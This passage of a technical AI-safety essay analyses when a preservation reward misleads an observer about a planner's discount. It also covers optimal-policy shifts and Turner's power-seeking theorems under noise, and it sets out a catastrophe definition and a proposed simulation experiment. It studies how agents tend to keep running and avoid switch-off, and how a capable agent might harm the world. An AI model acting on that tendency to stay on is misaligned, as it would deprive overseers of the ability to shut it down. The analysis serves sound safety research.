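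|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 100% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 50% | 57% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 10% | 33% |

At γ = 0.9, the failures can occur in a tenth, two-thirds or all of the worlds, even though Alice is the same person in each case.

A held clock lasts 1/ε steps on average, Alice looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, and the observer arrives after about 1/(1 − g) steps. Premise 4 fails when the clock's average life is longer than Alice's horizon but shorter than the observer's wait. With γ = 0.9 and g = 0.99, it fails for clocks that last between 10 and 100 steps on average. Alice maintains clocks that would break sooner because the risk is large enough, and holding is the better plan for clocks that last longer because the observer will probably arrive before they break.

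Slow hazards are especially troublesome when the planner is only moderately short-sighted. A robot with γ = 0.5 neglects so many clocks that almost any test would reveal the problem. A robot with γ = 0.9 maintains every clock with a breakage rate above 10% per step and neglects every clock with a lower rate, so it would pass a test that used only quick hazards.

The figures in the table describe one family of worlds and are not estimates for real households. Small changes to the family alter them. If each trip to the workshop took ten steps instead of one, Alice would hold whenever ε was below 1 − γ¹⁰, so at γ = 0.99 the share in the first column would rise from 1% to about 10%. Each failure would also be less serious, because a maintained clock would be on the wall for only one step in eleven. If Alice were penalised for a broken clock instead of rewarded for a working one on the wall, no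 row would have any failures.

### How often the best plan changes with the discount

A more general approach is to examine when a planner's best policy changes with γ. Premise 4 cannot fail if the preservation reward has the same set of best policies at γ and at g, because the plan that suits Alice then also suits the observer.

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) defines an optimal policy shift as a change in the best policy when the discount factor γ changes. Turner proves that these shifts never occur in a world without noise if only one state is rewarded, but gives an example of one in a noisy world with four states. In that example, an action reaches the rewarded state with probability ½, and the best policy changes at γ = ½, as it would if the alternative were certain to reach that state but took one step longer.

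Another of Turner's results helps explain the example of the shelf that Alice could put up with tape or screws. Without noise, there are no shifts if every rewarded state has the same reward, all other states share a lower reward, and people can stay in each rewarded state. Rewarding "the shelf is up" doesn't meet the last condition, because a taped shelf falls whatever Alice does.

Reversing the sign of a reward can make the planner's choice shift with the discount factor γ, even without noise. Suppose a state carries a penalty of 1 for each step spent in it. One route passes through it at step 1 and never returns, while the other reaches it at step 2 and stays. The total discounted penalty is γ for the first route and γ²/(1 − γ) for the second, so the planner switches from the second to the first when γ exceeds ½. Penalties for harm can therefore be sensitive to discounting in worlds where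 a reward for the observed state isn't.

For rewards in general, it is easy to find cases where the best action shifts as γ changes. Turner's thesis proves an exact criterion for when a deterministic world allows some reward with such a shift, and remarks that most deterministic worlds meet it. Turner also conjectures that if one reward in a world has a shift, almost all of them do. For noisy worlds, Turner only conjectures that a similar criterion exists, so the thesis provides no quick test for identifying worlds where premise 4 might fail.

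Turner also bounds the number of shifts. For any one reward, the range of γ splits into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) also explains. In a world with n states, the values of two policies from the same starting state can cross at most 2n − 1 times, or 19 times if n = 10. But a world has many pairs of policies, so with ten states and two actions, Turner's bound on the number of different sets of best policies is about 100 million. The conjecture is that the true limit grows only with the square of n. If so, the proven bound is far too loose to show how often shifts happen.

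A designer who wants a γ high enough to be safe needs to know where the last shift occurs. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, review noisy worst cases in which the horizon 1/(1 − γ) has to grow roughly as 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states. With 60 states, that is about a million steps. We can't infer a typical threshold from these worst cases.

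The bounds assume that all transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator, because no bound exists otherwise. The clock's threshold is 1 − ε, so if every probability is a multiple of 0.01, any γ above 0.99 is enough.

*On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) points out that a handful of states can be responsible for a very high threshold for γ. For example, a robot might need a γ of 0.9999 to preserve one antique clock, but only 0.9 to preserve everything else in the house.

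### What "most rewards" means when outcomes are random

Turner and colleagues proved that in worlds with certain symmetries, most rewards make it best to keep options open, which for a robot usually includes staying switched on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that "most" refers to permutations, meaning that one takes any reward, reassigns its values to the states in every possible way, and counts how many of the resulting rewards favour each choice. If this method worked in noisy worlds, it would allow claims about typical rewards without specifying how likely each reward is.

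The theorems formally allow random transitions, but their symmetry condition is strict. When choices are judged by long-run average reward, the long-run patterns available after one action must include an exact copy of those available after the other, with only the states swapped. Critics have argued that noise nearly always rules this out. A robot that is switched off stays in one state for ever. If something in the room keeps moving at random, no policy can hold the world in one state while the robot is running, so none of the running robot's long-run patterns can match being switched off. Turner and colleagues accept that irregular randomness can make the condition hard to satisfy, and leave almost symmetrical worlds to future work.

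A small example suggests that noise can make the conclusion false as well as invalidate the proof. A robot can switch itself off for good, or keep running in a room where a picture hangs either straight or crooked. Each of the three states gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1, and the robot maximises its long-run average reward.

| What the robot can do about the picture | Share of rewards that favour running |
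|---|---|
| Keep it in either position for certain | 67% |
| Keep it in the preferred position 70% of the time | 57% |
| Nothing | 50% |

The tendency to keep running gets weaker as noise reduces the robot's control, and the stricter claim about permutations can fail. Suppose two of the three states have a reward of 1 and the third has a reward of 0. If the robot controls the picture completely, none of the three permutations makes switching off strictly better. With 70% control, two of them do, because being off gives a certain reward of 1 while staying on gives an average of 0.7.

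So critics seem right that the theorems establish little about most noisy worlds, although a weaker tendency may still be common there. Neither the theorems nor this weaker tendency would show how often premise 4 fails, because that premise concerns the reward for one particular state. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that designers try to write good rewards, so the rewards that matter in practice are not an even sample of all permutations.

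### How much a failure costs

A failure of premise 4 may lower the likelihood of s by a tiny amount or by nearly all of it. Jiang and colleagues proved a bound in 2015, which Arumugam and colleagues quote, on how much a short-sighted plan can lose when someone more patient evaluates it. For the preservation reward in a world the planner knows exactly, it implies that the likelihood of s falls short of its maximum by at most

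(g − γ)/(1 − γ)

With g = 0.99, the bound is 0.5 for γ = 0.98 and 0.9 for γ = 0.9. Typical losses can be much smaller. For clocks with ε uniform between 0 and 0.1, γ = 0.9 and g = 0.99, premise 4 fails in 90% of worlds. In those worlds, the probability of finding the clock working on the wall is on average 0.31 lower than with maintenance.

But a lost clock and a lost city could lower a likelihood by the same amount. To compare them, one needs a scale based on what people value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose one with two reference points:

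- The baseline value is the expected return, by the designer's own preferences, if nobody deploys the agent.
- The orthogonal value is the expected return of a course of events that has nothing to do with those preferences. Of all such courses, the definition takes the one whose probability distribution has the shortest description as a computer program.

Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

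V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value)

At η = 0, the agent does no better than if it had been absent, and at η = 1, it has destroyed everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one. A robot that knocks over a vase does only slightly worse than if it had been absent.

The baseline value is usually the higher of the two because the way the world is already going carries information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues cite past human activity, as the preservation argument does, and add that people will keep improving things after the agent arrives.

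Their worked example is a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. The designer wants the world to be near one square, the good one, and to avoid another, the bad one. Past activity has already brought the world fairly close to the good square. Without an agent, the world stays where it is with probability 0.2 at each step and otherwise moves one square closer to the good square. With γ = 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the quality of the present state and 3.7 from the improvement people are expected to make. The orthogonal value is 0 because the good and bad squares cancel out when the course of events is chosen without regard to either.

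An agent that kept the grid exactly as it found it would earn 4.1, because it would prevent all further improvement. By the definition, that is about 0.47-catastrophic, nearly halfway to losing everything of value. If the designer were extremely patient, it would be about 0.57-catastrophic, since the world would otherwise spend almost all its time on the best square. If the designer were very short-sighted, the loss would be very small. So a preservation reward that works perfectly can still lose a lot of value, and how much depends on the designer's discount.

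The definition works less well in very small worlds. Suppose Alice is equally likely to prefer any of the clock's three states: on the wall, in the workshop or broken. A course of events chosen without regard to her wishes would then match them a third of the time. A held clock eventually matches them less often, so the definition would count a single broken clock as worse than a total catastrophe.

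Marklund and colleagues concede that the drop in their grid isn't obviously catastrophic either, and turn to the building game *Minecraft*. They imagine a player who has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion blocks. A random arrangement of those blocks would almost certainly contain no buildings or parks. The other simple distributions would be about as bad, because a very short program can't describe a city. All of these outcomes would still be much better than the worst case, such as a city of spider-shaped buildings for someone with a phobia of spiders. The argument is informal and assumes an ordinary programming language, since one could invent a language in which the perfect city has the shortest description.

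The scale also averages over uncertainty, so a certain loss of 1% of the gap and a 1% chance of losing the whole gap are both 0.01-catastrophic. Someone worried about rare disasters would want to record the two separately. As with an inaction baseline, letting Alice's clock break counts as no loss if it would have broken anyway.

How bad a failure can get depends on what the agent can do. A companion paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), gives conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe and a fixed goal about outcomes leads to catastrophe only when the agent is highly capable. For example, an untrained humanoid robot would fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world.

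They argue that making such a goal safe would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. Preservation is appealing because the present state already supplies much of this information. But the grid shows that a capable agent might use it to stop the world from getting better.

### An experiment on random worlds

A fairly small experiment could settle how often premise 4 fails in a stated family of random worlds. For each world, it would go like this:

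1. Draw a reward at random and let simulated people pursue it as well as possible with discount γ.
2. Stop them at a random time set by g. The state they are in is s.
3. Find the best policy for the preservation reward on s with discount γ, from the same starting state, and calculate the probability that the observer would see s.
4. Find the highest probability that any policy could give. This is the best policy for the same reward with discount g.
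5. Count a failure if the first probability is lower than the second, and record the difference.

The first two steps matter because an observer only sees states that people's actions have led to. Choosing s uniformly from all states would give weight to many that an observer would never see.

The choice of worlds would probably affect the result most. Existing methods for generating worlds are a useful start, but they leave out worlds where failures are likely. In the worlds of Arumugam and colleagues, every action can lead to any of five states, so nothing can stay broken. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) lets the experimenter set the number of states, the number of actions and how many states each action can lead to. It puts the reward in the state hardest to reach, yet the best policy typically gets there in about ten steps. An observer who waits a hundred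 steps would find few slow processes in such a world.

The generator should therefore also produce states that nobody can leave, with the chance of entering them varying from about 0.1 to 0.0001 per step. It should include some actions that prevent the damage but take extra time, as the workshop does. Without these additions, a low failure rate might only show that the worlds lacked the conditions that cause the failures.

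The experiment should vary γ and g separately, from about 0.5 to 0.999, along with the amount of noise and the share of inescapable states. As a check on the code, it should find no failures when transitions are deterministic or when g = γ. A second run could replace the perfect planners with softmax ones, because with softmax planners another reward can explain s better even when the road is noiseless.

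The size of each failure is as important as the number of failures. One measure of size is the planning loss, which is the term *POMRL* (2022) uses for the return an agent gives up when it plans with a lower discount than the one used to evaluate it. For the preservation reward in a known world, 1 − g times this loss is exactly the drop in the likelihood of s. The experiment should also record how many states in each world have failures, so that a failure in one state doesn't make the whole world look dangerous.

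If people cannot reach s, all policies tie under the preservation reward. Policies can also tie at a single value of γ, and *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* gives a case where a policy that is optimal at a high γ doesn't have the best long-run average. The experiment's results should therefore include the best and worst likelihood among tied policies.

An observer would be misled if some other reward made s more likely than the preservation reward does, as the penalty for a broken clock did. This could be checked, because ten states and two actions give only 1,024 policies, and a linear programme can test whether some reward on states makes a given policy the unique best one at γ. If none of the policies that make s more likely passes this test, the preservation reward is still the best explanation of s among rewards on states that have a unique best policy.

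About 10,000 worlds per setting would be enough to estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point, and an ordinary computer could solve worlds of this size quickly. The estimate would apply only to worlds the generator produces. Applying it to households would require measuring how long things there last without care and comparing that with how far ahead their owners plan.
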